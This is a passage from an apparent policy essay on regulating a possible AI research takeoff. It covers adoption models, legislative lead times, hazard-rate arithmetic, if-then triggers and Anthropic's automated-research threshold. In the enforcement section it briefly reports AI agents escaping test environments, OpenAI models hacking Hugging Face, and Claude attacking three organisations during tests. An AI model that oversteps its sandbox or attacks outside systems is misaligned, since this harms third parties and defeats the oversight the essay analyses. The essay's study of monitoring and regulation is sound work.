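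Acemoglu and Lensman explain that a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage if it goes wrong and because a short delay loses little of its value when most of its benefits lie far in the future. This holds in the long run but not at the start. Their numbers imply that the first sectors should adopt the faster-improving technology after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18, because the faster one pulls ahead of the old technology sooner.

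Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, since they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct this. Where that is impractical, the government can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Their version of waiting therefore requires regulation from the beginning.

Gans objects that people may have to use AI to find out what harm it does. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence builds up at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts the technology, which Gans calls lab learning. But researchers cannot easily find out in a laboratory whether AI tutors will make pupils lazy over several years, or how a flood of false news will affect an election. If harms appear only in use, faster adoption reveals them sooner.

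Gans's model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The chance of discovering an existing harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. If adoption is reversible, society should adopt fully whenever the chance of harm is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), where δ is the weight it gives to the second period. (The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but Gans's working gives a plus.) With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, this threshold is 39%. Without learning, it would be b/d, or 25%.

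The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period, according to the model with these numbers. The last column assumes that laboratory tests have a 50% chance of finding a harm if one exists.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All | All |
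| 20% | All | All | 69% | None |
| 27% | None | All | 45% | None |
| 35% | None | All | None | None |

At a 20% chance of harm, the best choice ranges from adopting everywhere to adopting nowhere, even though the benefits and the damage are the same in every column. Irreversibility favours caution under both kinds of learning. But if people can learn only by using a technology, it can be worth trying an irreversible one in part of the economy even when its expected effect is slightly negative.

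#### Which kind of learning fits takeoff

Gans's argument is convincing for the harms he mainly has in mind, such as misinformation and job losses, but much less so for takeoff. Because takeoff would probably begin inside one company, faster adoption elsewhere would reveal little about it. And if the danger is a permanent loss of control, society can't learn from the accident afterward. Evaluators can still learn a good deal from tests and from how companies use AI internally, which is closer to lab learning.

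However, lab learning does not happen just because time passes. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the evidence arrives whatever anyone does. In reality, somebody has to run the tests, and companies have to let them. If companies redact as much as Anthropic did, a year can pass without the public learning much. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, concludes that the reason to pause AI is to learn during the pause. Learning is also the reason to pause regulation.

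Two other models consider limited trials as a way to learn before committing. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first either allow a system's immediate release or require a limited trial, then use the results of any trial to approve or withdraw the system. They find that taxes alone do not work as well, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what developers believe. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, studies companies deciding when to install AI. In that model, a pilot project is better than waiting exactly when the information the company gains is worth more than the pilot costs.

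Requiring developers to report safety tests and allow outside evaluation would be like a pilot program for regulators. It would commit the government to little, and officials would learn things while they wait that they would otherwise miss. Leicht supports such transparency rules because they make sense whatever methods developers use next. Rinehart opposes rushed state laws but writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. Better detection also requires access to what companies know.

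Leicht saw a political weakness in such modest rules. A campaigner who calls AI the biggest risk in history and then asks for a reporting requirement sounds as if she doesn't believe her own warning, and politicians who want to lead on an issue usually prefer a solution that matches its size. After objections, he conceded that some legislators will support only the smallest measures, but he still thought advocates needed a more complete plan and that nobody yet knew enough to write one.

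## How long regulation takes to start working

An early start is worthwhile only if q, the chance that takeoff comes when only an early start would have helped, is above the previous section's threshold. To estimate q, a government needs to know its lead time as well as the likely date of takeoff. Recent AI rules have taken from less than a year to more than seven years to go from proposal to binding duties.

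### From proposal to enforcement

After a law passes, it still has to enter into force, its duties have to begin to apply, and an authority needs the power to punish breaches. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026.

| Rule | Proposed | Passed or signed | Duties apply | Time from proposal to duties |
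|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 (enforceable from August 2026) | 4 years 4 months (5 years 4 months to enforcement) |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 6 years 8 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems inside products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 7 years 4 months |
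| EU ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent | 2026 (added to a bill from November 2025) | July 2026 | December 2026 | Less than 1 year |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Illinois' SB 315 | | July 2026 | Audits from 2028 | About 1½ years from signing |

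Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models late, so the time to enforcement is shorter, about three years, if counted from June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its version of them. The duties applied for a year before the Commission could investigate developers or order them to correct anything (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

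Official timetables can also slip. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. Stand-alone systems got 16 more months and those inside products got a year. The preamble cites delays in writing the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and in setting up national authorities. Even after the new dates, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, and providers of systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

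The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, eight months after the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That is fast for an EU law, though legislators probably find it easier to agree on a postponement than on new duties. But during the negotiations in 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, also added the ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December, when the Commission's guidelines on it were still a draft, open for comments until January, according to The Brussels Times's *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

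California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It took a year to take effect, or almost two years counting from the introduction of SB 1047, a more demanding bill that legislators introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed that September. Duties to publish and report can begin soon after a governor signs a bill, because companies can write the documents themselves. Audits take longer, because somebody has to train the auditors and decide what they should check.

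#### When a rule affects developers

A regulator with legal powers still needs time to use them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, about half a year after the disclosures. On Chan and colleagues' figures, the pace of AI progress would double in less than ten months once AI did all the research, so a regulator this slow would use up more than half of that time before opening a case.

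The AI Act may not cover the start of a takeoff. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so many experts doubt that it applies to these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official believes it can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. But a company that used an unreleased model to speed up its own research might not affect that market until takeoff was well under way.

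Understaffing could slow enforcement further. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Some effects come before a rule can be enforced, however. Several leading developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in the summer of 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone. Companies that expect a rule may prepare for it, particularly if compliance is cheap. A company racing to automate its research has less reason to follow an expensive rule before it has to.

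### Faster instruments

Executive orders can take effect much sooner than laws. In October 2023, President Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies training the largest AI models. He could do this because the Defense Production Act of 1950 already let the government demand information from industry. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, in January 2025. Because a new president can revoke them, executive orders are a poor basis for rules that may have to last until the 2030s.

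Agencies can move just as fast when they already have legal powers and staff. On 29 October 2026, The New York Times reported that US officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed had already been accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department closed a loophole in its chip rules on 16 November and put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist a week later.

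Commerce agents had spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, so the process took longer than the apparent lead time of under four weeks. The department could have acted a year earlier, and a short legal lead time helps little if officials wait for a scandal before using their powers.

Voluntary agreements are faster still. In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with Trump that includes internal and external auditors for AI safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). It could help if companies already want to follow it and fear only that their competitors won't. It offers much less protection if a company finds during takeoff that keeping its promise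 would mean losing the lead.

### What the US government has done since October

Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In December, AP still found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, or on whether federal rules should override state ones.

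Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's elections and will take control in January 2027. They will have 56 Senate seats, so they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most laws require, and eleven to override a veto. Trump, who has opposed binding safety rules, remains president until January 2029. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* concludes that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle.

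The FRONTIER Act is the proposal closest to the subject of takeoff. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

These obstacles make the federal lead time very uncertain. If Congress passed a law in mid-2027, its duties would begin between autumn 2027 and the end of 2028, assuming a delay of three to 18 months, roughly the range in the state laws. If the law had to wait for a new president and then took nine months to pass, the same delay would mean the duties began between early 2030 and spring 2031. The lead time from a decision made in January 2027 could therefore be less than one year or more than four.

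Congress can obtain information sooner. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, but the companies can decline because no law requires them to comply. State laws will meanwhile remain the main binding rules in the United States, since the new Congress is, according to National Law Review, much less likely to override them.

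### Which takeoff dates make an early start worthwhile

If regulation has a lead time of L years, a government that starts now will have working rules from year L, rather than from year L + W if it waits W years. Starting now therefore makes a difference only if takeoff comes between those two dates, because both sets of rules would be too late for an earlier takeoff and in time for a later one.

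The simplest way to calculate the chance of landing in this window is to assume a constant hazard h, measured continuously. The chance that takeoff has not begun by year t is then e^(−ht), so

q = e^(−hL) − e^(−h(L+W))

The table uses a lead time and a wait of two years each, which gives q = e^(−2h) − e^(−4h). Percentages are rounded.

| h | Chance of takeoff within a year | Median time to takeoff | Takeoff before year 2: both too late | Takeoff in years 2 to 4: only an early start helps | Takeoff after year 4: both in time |
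|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 14 years | 10% | 9% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 3½ years | 33% | 22% | 45% |
| 0.35 | 30% | 2 years | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1½ years | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| 1 | 63% | 8 months | 86% | 12% | 2% |

The value of starting early rises at first as timelines get shorter, then falls. Someone who expects takeoff in the 2040s can usually accept a two-year wait, while someone who expects it within months should have little hope that the law will work in time, even if the government starts now. The chance that an early start makes the difference peaks at h = ln((L + W)/L)/W, or about 0.35 here, where the median time to takeoff equals the lead time, the two years the law takes to work.

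All five values of q exceed the 3% threshold in the previous section's basic example, but not all exceed the higher thresholds that apply when a bad early rule might block a better one. A government therefore still has to consider what kind of rule it would pass.

The next table applies the calculation to actual lead times. It compares starting in January 2027 with waiting until January 2029, when the next president takes office. One column uses the hypothetical forecast from the first section, in which the median date of takeoff is 2030, and assumes a 12% chance of takeoff each year after 2031. The last column uses a constant h of 0.5.

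| Instrument with a similar lead time | Takeoff dates for which starting in 2027 helps | Chance, hypothetical forecast | Chance, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (3 months) | April 2027 to April 2029 | 31% | 56% |
| SB 53 (1 year) | January 2028 to January 2030 | 26% | 38% |
| RAISE Act (1 year 10 months) | November 2028 to November 2030 | 20% | 25% |
| AI Act, enforcement for general-purpose models (5 years 4 months) | May 2032 to May 2034 | 9% | 4% |

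A law as slow as the AI Act would start working too late for most early takeoffs, even if a government began work on it tomorrow. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, which is too soon for any of these laws to start working, even one as quick as SB 53. Someone who believes that forecast should look for measures that work within months.

The high figures for the executive order apply only if the government waits the full two years whatever happens. A government that can act in three months could instead issue the order when it sees a warning sign. That would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting, as long as the sign came at least three months before takeoff and officials acted on it.

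#### What the calculation leaves out

Real hazard rates probably fall after the next few years, as the first section explained, so more of the risk comes before slow rules can work than if the rates were constant.

The lead time may also change while the government waits. After a serious accident, a legislature might pass in months what would otherwise take years. If h is 0.2 and waiting two years cuts the lead time from two years to one, the window closes after year 3 instead of year 4, and q falls from 22% to 12%. An early regime can also be delayed. If h is 0.5, a 16-month delay like the one for the EU's high-risk duties roughly halves the chance that the rules are working when takeoff begins.

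The formula treats rules as useless before year L and fully effective afterwards. In practice, companies may prepare early, and a rule that arrives a few months into takeoff may still do some good. But rules that give safety researchers more time have to start well before takeoff, which effectively lengthens the lead time.

Regulation might also change the date of takeoff. A strict rule could delay it, and a company that expected one might rush to finish a training run before the rule took effect. The calculation leaves out both effects, so it can show whether starting early is likely to matter, but not what a particular rule would achieve.

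### Which dates to design for

A government has limited staff and legislative time, so it has to decide which takeoff dates to prepare for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of each timeline from its leverage, which is how much good a strategy would do if that timeline turned out to be right. Multiplying the two gives the weight the timeline should get in planning, so the most likely date is not always the best one to prepare for. For instance, a law with a two-year lead time has almost no leverage over a takeoff next year, however likely that is.

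In an invented example, officials in January 2027 compare a reporting and inspection rule that would work within a year with a full licensing regime that would take four. The benefit of each for a given takeoff date is rated from 0 to 10.

| Takeoff | Chance | Benefit of inspection rule | Benefit of licensing regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| 2032 | 30% | 5 | 8 |
| 2040 | 50% | 1 | 6 |
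| Weighted total | | 4.0 | 5.4 |

The licensing regime does better overall. If the chances for 2028 and 2040 were 50% and 20% instead, the totals would be 6.7 for the inspection rule and 3.6 for licensing. Officials who agree about what each measure would do can therefore still disagree about which to pass first if they give those dates different chances.

#### The case for short timelines first

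People who want to focus on short timelines argue that fewer people are preparing for them, so each extra person or rule makes more of a difference. They also argue that AI is more likely to take over if takeoff comes soon, so there is more risk to reduce.

Forethought's note, which its authors describe as rough, accepts both points but says they leave out a good deal. If AI research is not fully automated until 2035, people who want to reduce the risk will have more money and better ideas by then, and takeoff will probably be slower. But governments and other funders will probably also be doing more, so fewer good opportunities may be left.

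Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better, so the note's two authors each estimated the chances of avoiding other bad outcomes, such as a few people seizing control of most of the world's resources or a war between great powers. Both concluded that the future would be worth most if full automation came in 2035. An early date makes extreme concentration of power more likely, and a date as late as 2045 makes it more likely that authoritarian governments will control AI.

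One author estimated that the future would be 1.29 times as valuable if AI research were automated in 2035 rather than 2027, and the other estimated 1.54 times. If the two dates are equally likely, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore concentrate on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. If 2035 were twice as likely, they would need a reduction of about 2.6 to 3.1 points.

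These numbers are guesses, and Forethought says that doing the exercise on a different day could have changed which date came out best. Its more useful conclusion is that leverage depends on what someone has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can work on takeover risk immediately should probably focus on short timelines. Money is easier to spend well with more time, so Forethought thinks funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035. Efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups that use AI, may have the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away.

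The note is about how people concerned with AI risk should use their careers and donations, but similar reasoning applies to governments. Officials who already understand how AI companies work are scarce and can be useful now, for example by inspecting internal models. Funding to train auditors will help more if takeoff is several years away.

#### Ord's case for a portfolio

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that governments should do more to hedge against an early takeoff than its probability alone would suggest, because they are least prepared for it. He thinks people already working on AI risk, who hear many pleas for projects that would help in the next few years, may instead neglect work that takes five years or longer to have an effect, such as founding a research field or building an organisation.

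He gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He forecasts a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

This argument is much weaker for someone who expects takeoff sooner. If takeoff has a constant hazard rate of h per year, and a project that takes five years is worthless once takeoff has begun, the project keeps e^(−5h) of its expected value. That is 78% when h is 0.05, 37% when h is 0.2, and 8% when h is 0.5. When h is 0.5, a new regulator that needs five years to become competent would be the better choice only if it were more than 12 times as valuable as a measure that works immediately.

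Few governments should be confident enough in an h of 0.5 to abandon slower work entirely. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026 implied a 28% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next one, and 37% after that term ends in January 2033 or never. Kokotajlo now expects earlier dates, but his early 2026 forecast was already much earlier than most experts'.

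A government can give some weight to all these periods by starting quick measures, such as incident reports and inspections, while it works on a full regulator. The two compete for legislative time, but inspectors who start in 2027 will learn things that the regulator needs to know. Ord warns against fitting long-term work too closely to today's world. By 2035, different companies may lead AI development, and the best models may work in ways that nobody has thought of yet. A law that lists dangerous training methods could be useless by then, but experienced inspectors could adapt to new methods.

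## Preparing powers and triggers in advance

A government that isn't ready to choose between regulating now and waiting can shorten the time it would need to regulate later. It can first hire staff, gain access to company information and pass laws that grant flexible powers, and leave heavier duties until the case for them is clearer. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes a detailed case for this approach. Winter and Bullock work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation.

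Winter and Bullock assume that AI might cause a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that the institutions to provide it take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but start building those institutions at once. They distrust detailed early rules because governments have often predicted technology badly. In 1992, for example, the United States passed a law on home taping, and personal computers soon made most of it obsolete.

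The approach is "radical" because they want governments to commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to it. They argue that even a 5% chance of helping would justify this when so much is at stake. That argument is more convincing for money than for political capital. By their own count, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a campaign for one AI bill may leave no room for another.

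### What preparation gains

If the hazard rate is a constant h and the lead time is L years, the chance that takeoff begins before the rules work is 1 − e^(−hL). If h is 0.5 per year, cutting the lead time from two years to six months lowers that chance from 63% to 22%.

| h | Decide now, two-year lead time | Decide now, already prepared, six-month lead time | Prepare for a year, then decide, six-month lead time |
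|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 2% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 22% | 53% |
| 1 | 86% | 39% | 78% |

The 22% applies to a government that has already finished preparing when it decides to regulate. The last column applies to a government that starts from nothing and needs a year to prepare, because takeoff can also begin during that year. Its 53% is still better than 63%, and it decides with a year's more evidence. But governments gain much more by preparing before they know whether they will need to, which is a good reason to start preparing even if takeoff seems unlikely soon.

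Preparation can remove only some of the steps in the lead time. Suppose the two years consist of nine months to pass a law, six to write detailed rules, and nine to hire and train inspectors. Trained staff and good information could remove most of the last 15 months, but only a power that is already law can remove the first nine. Winter and Bullock recommend, in general terms, conditional rules, but they say their specific proposals "aren't weighty substantive authorities", and they deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. In this example, their specific proposals might therefore cut the lead time only to nine months. With an h of 0.5, that means a 31% chance that takeoff comes first.

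### The measures and what they cost developers

| Measure | Winter and Bullock's proposal | Likely cost to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers send safety-test results and details of their security to a federal agency, and publish less sensitive information | Staff time and some risk of leaks |
| Audits | Outside auditors check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it | More staff time and wider access to secrets |
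| Whistleblower protection | Employees can report serious dangers to the government even if nobody has broken a law | Some unfounded lawsuits and possible loss of trade secrets |
| Government testing | Congress gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent legal basis and more money | Small if developers can decline or carry on during the tests |
| Security | The government writes voluntary standards for protecting models from theft and could make them a condition of federal contracts | Better security, for companies that want the contracts |
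| Hiring | Agencies pay more and keep a reserve of private-sector experts to call in an emergency | Almost none |
| State laws | Congress leaves them in force until it has federal rules to replace them | Rules that may differ between states |

Some of these measures would fill gaps. California's SB 53 gives its extra whistleblower protection only to employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks, so an engineer who discovered a danger by chance might not qualify. The United States gives its AI testing centre roughly a tenth of what Britain gives its AI Security Institute.

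Winter and Bullock claim that the whole package would place only negligible burdens on AI companies. This is plausible for reporting, since they estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The tests and security work behind each email would take much longer, but leading companies already do much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the rule but didn't object to the basic idea.

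Audits cost more, as Winter and Bullock concede, but probably not much more. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working for eleven weeks, plus the time of the staff it interviewed. Even if Anthropic spent several times as much effort, that would be small for a company of its size.

The claim is weakest for tests that a company must pass before it can use a model. Winter and Bullock include mandatory government testing in a short preview of the essay. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If each had needed two weeks of tests before internal use, its researchers would have had to use an older model for about six weeks of those four months. That delay isn't negligible for a company racing its competitors. Supporters of preparation should therefore describe mandatory pre-use testing as a real restriction and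 defend it as one.

### Visibility into automated research

A regulator also needs to know what companies are doing with their unreleased models. Chan and colleagues say governments' first priority should be visibility into automated AI research. They find that existing reporting requirements either cover internal use poorly or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Winter is one of the paper's 22 authors, so it isn't fully independent support for his essay.

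Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems that do research. This would help economists estimate the returns to research effort, and therefore whether takeoff can sustain itself. Companies would also report what fraction of research contributions comes from AI and how quickly their algorithms are improving, which would help detect a takeoff that has already started. They would also report how they decide whether to give an AI system a wider role in research, how they oversee it, and what incidents it has caused.

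The strictest requirements would apply to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed a fixed level of it. Governments could go further and have independent evaluators test models before internal use, or place evaluators inside the companies permanently, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Resident inspectors would cost developers more than reports, but they could see a change within days instead of waiting for the next report.

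### How a trigger works

Winter and Bullock suggest that governments consider if-then commitments, rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. Companies use the same structure in their safety policies. For example, a company might promise to install stronger filters before release if a model can give serious help with building a biological weapon. An if-then law has to specify what to measure, who measures it and what happens when the result crosses the threshold.

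| Possible trigger | Who has the data | Why it might fire too early | Why it might fire too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's 50% time horizon reaches one working week | METR, for models it can test | Benchmark tasks are tidier than real research | The best model may be internal |
| AI carries out more than half of AI research | The company | Much of the counted work may have little value | The company may define research narrowly |
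| The pace of progress doubles | The company, and any evaluator it admits | The company may only be catching up with competitors | Scores can take months to reveal a change |
| An AI agent escapes a test environment | The company or its victims | An accident may have nothing to do with takeoff | Takeoff may begin without an incident |

A trigger set at a one-week time horizon would have fired in September, when GPT-6 Astra reached about that length. Naam's figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* suggest this would have been a false alarm, since OpenAI's agents could reliably complete only much shorter tasks in real research. A trigger based on real research tasks would avoid that problem, but the regulator would depend on companies for the data.

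#### False alarms and missed alarms

Any trigger that relies on a noisy measurement will sometimes fire by mistake and sometimes fail to fire. Suppose a regulator wants to act if a company is improving its models 2.5 times as fast as before, but not if the true figure is 1.4. Her estimates are about as uncertain as METR's figure of 2x for Anthropic, where 1.3x or 3x would not have been a surprise. If we treat that as an 80% range, the trade-off looks like this:

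| Trigger fires at a measured pace of | False alarm when the true pace is 1.4x | Missed alarm when the true pace is 2.5x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 42% | 6% |
| 2x | 14% | 25% |
| 2.5x | 4% | 50% |

If the two possible true paces are equally likely, a trigger at 1.5x is better than one at 2x whenever a missed alarm does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a false one. If the faster pace has only a 10% chance, a missed alarm has to do about 13 times as much harm. In the basic example used earlier to decide when to regulate, having no working rules did 20 times as much harm as having bad ones. At that ratio, the lower trigger is better in both cases, even though it would often give a false alarm.

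Repeated measurement makes false alarms more common. If the regulator took four independent readings a year, a company with a true pace of 1.4x would set off the 2x trigger at least once in about 45% of years. She could require two high readings in a row, but that would delay her response by three months whenever the alarm was real.

A regulator can reduce the harm from false alarms by using two triggers with different consequences. At a 1.5x acceleration, inspectors might gain the right to examine a company's internal models and research records. At 2.5x, or after inspectors confirmed a smaller acceleration, stricter duties could begin. A false alarm at the lower level would take up a few weeks of staff time, and the inspection would help the regulator avoid a more serious mistake at the higher one.

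### Anthropic's threshold as a test case

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, contains a trigger of this kind. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated research. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" two years of progress, at the baseline rate, in a single year. The second also requires that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, and that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

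| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July | End of the period that Anthropic's August risk report covers |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report, which puts the acceleration below a factor of 2 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review |
| 9 November | The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 says Anthropic does not consider that the model meets the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic says in a stock-market filing that it has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models |

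The dates for the August report come from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

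#### The lag

METR published this judgement 113 days after the date it concerned. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old pace, in that time it made as much progress as it used to make in about seven and a half months. Slow measurement can therefore undo part of the benefit of preparing in advance. The chance that takeoff comes before working rules rises from 22% to 33% when 113 days are added to a six-month lead time, again with an h of 0.5.

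Anthropic warned in its original filing, on 26 October, that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. Benchmark scores are lagging indicators because researchers have to finish building a model before anyone can test it. The policy therefore lets Anthropic act on what it expects as well as what it has observed.

That makes the trigger faster but harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that the November filing does not name the future models or give the size and timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects. Anthropic had also redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's main assessment. A company can use private forecasts to trigger its own policy, but a regulator that did the same might struggle to defend its decision in court. A law could require companies to share their forecasts with inspectors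 in confidence.

#### What counts as a factor of 2

In its public report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The version METR read was less definite. According to Brinsa, it said the company might plausibly have exceeded a factor of 2 overall, though Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. From one indicator in that version, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 and suggested "roughly two" would have been a more informative description. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic had crossed that threshold.

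The choice of baseline adds to the ambiguity. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with two baselines, the pace the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. Suppose those rates were 8 and 10 benchmark points a year, and scores now rise by 18. The pace has more than doubled by the first baseline (2.25x) but not by the second (1.8x). The policy also doesn't specify how much of the doubling automation has to explain to count as a "substantial part". A law could specify one baseline and how to calculate it, or it could put the burden of proof on the company. For example, the trigger could fire unless the company showed inspectors that its pace was below 1.5x.

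#### Who decides

Anthropic wrote the threshold, collected the data, decided when it had met the threshold and chose what to do next. It can also change the threshold's wording. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that by August more detailed threshold definitions had replaced simple ones. More detail can make a threshold clearer, but a company that edits its own threshold could also rewrite it so that it is never met.

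Outside review helps, but its terms depend on the company. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review of another part of the August report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it removed nothing. Two weeks later, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about acceleration. A legal right of access would not depend on the company's preferences each time.

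Reviewers can still disagree. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a post by Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A government trigger therefore needs a named official to make the final decision by a fixed date, even if the evaluators disagree.

Financial regulation may have helped make Anthropic's decision public. The company announced it in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can be held liable for misleading investors, which gives them a reason to keep such documents accurate. Governments could create a similar incentive by penalising false statements in safety reports.

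#### What followed

A company should already know what it will do when it crosses a threshold. 80,000 Hours says Anthropic planned to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development by the time it reached this threshold. According to Zinner, the policy also calls for systematic tests of the models' alignment and better checks for ways around their safeguards. But in its November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Anthropic also says it cannot commit to acting alone on the stricter measures it recommends to the whole industry.

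On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said no safety or security incident had caused the delay. The reason for the delay suggests that Anthropic was not yet satisfied with its protections for the next model, 20 days after saying it had met the threshold.

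Someone also has to check that promised safeguards work. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but The Next Web reports that the filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors over the following eleven months. An inspector with access to the company's records might have found the gap much sooner.

### Expiry dates and mandatory reviews

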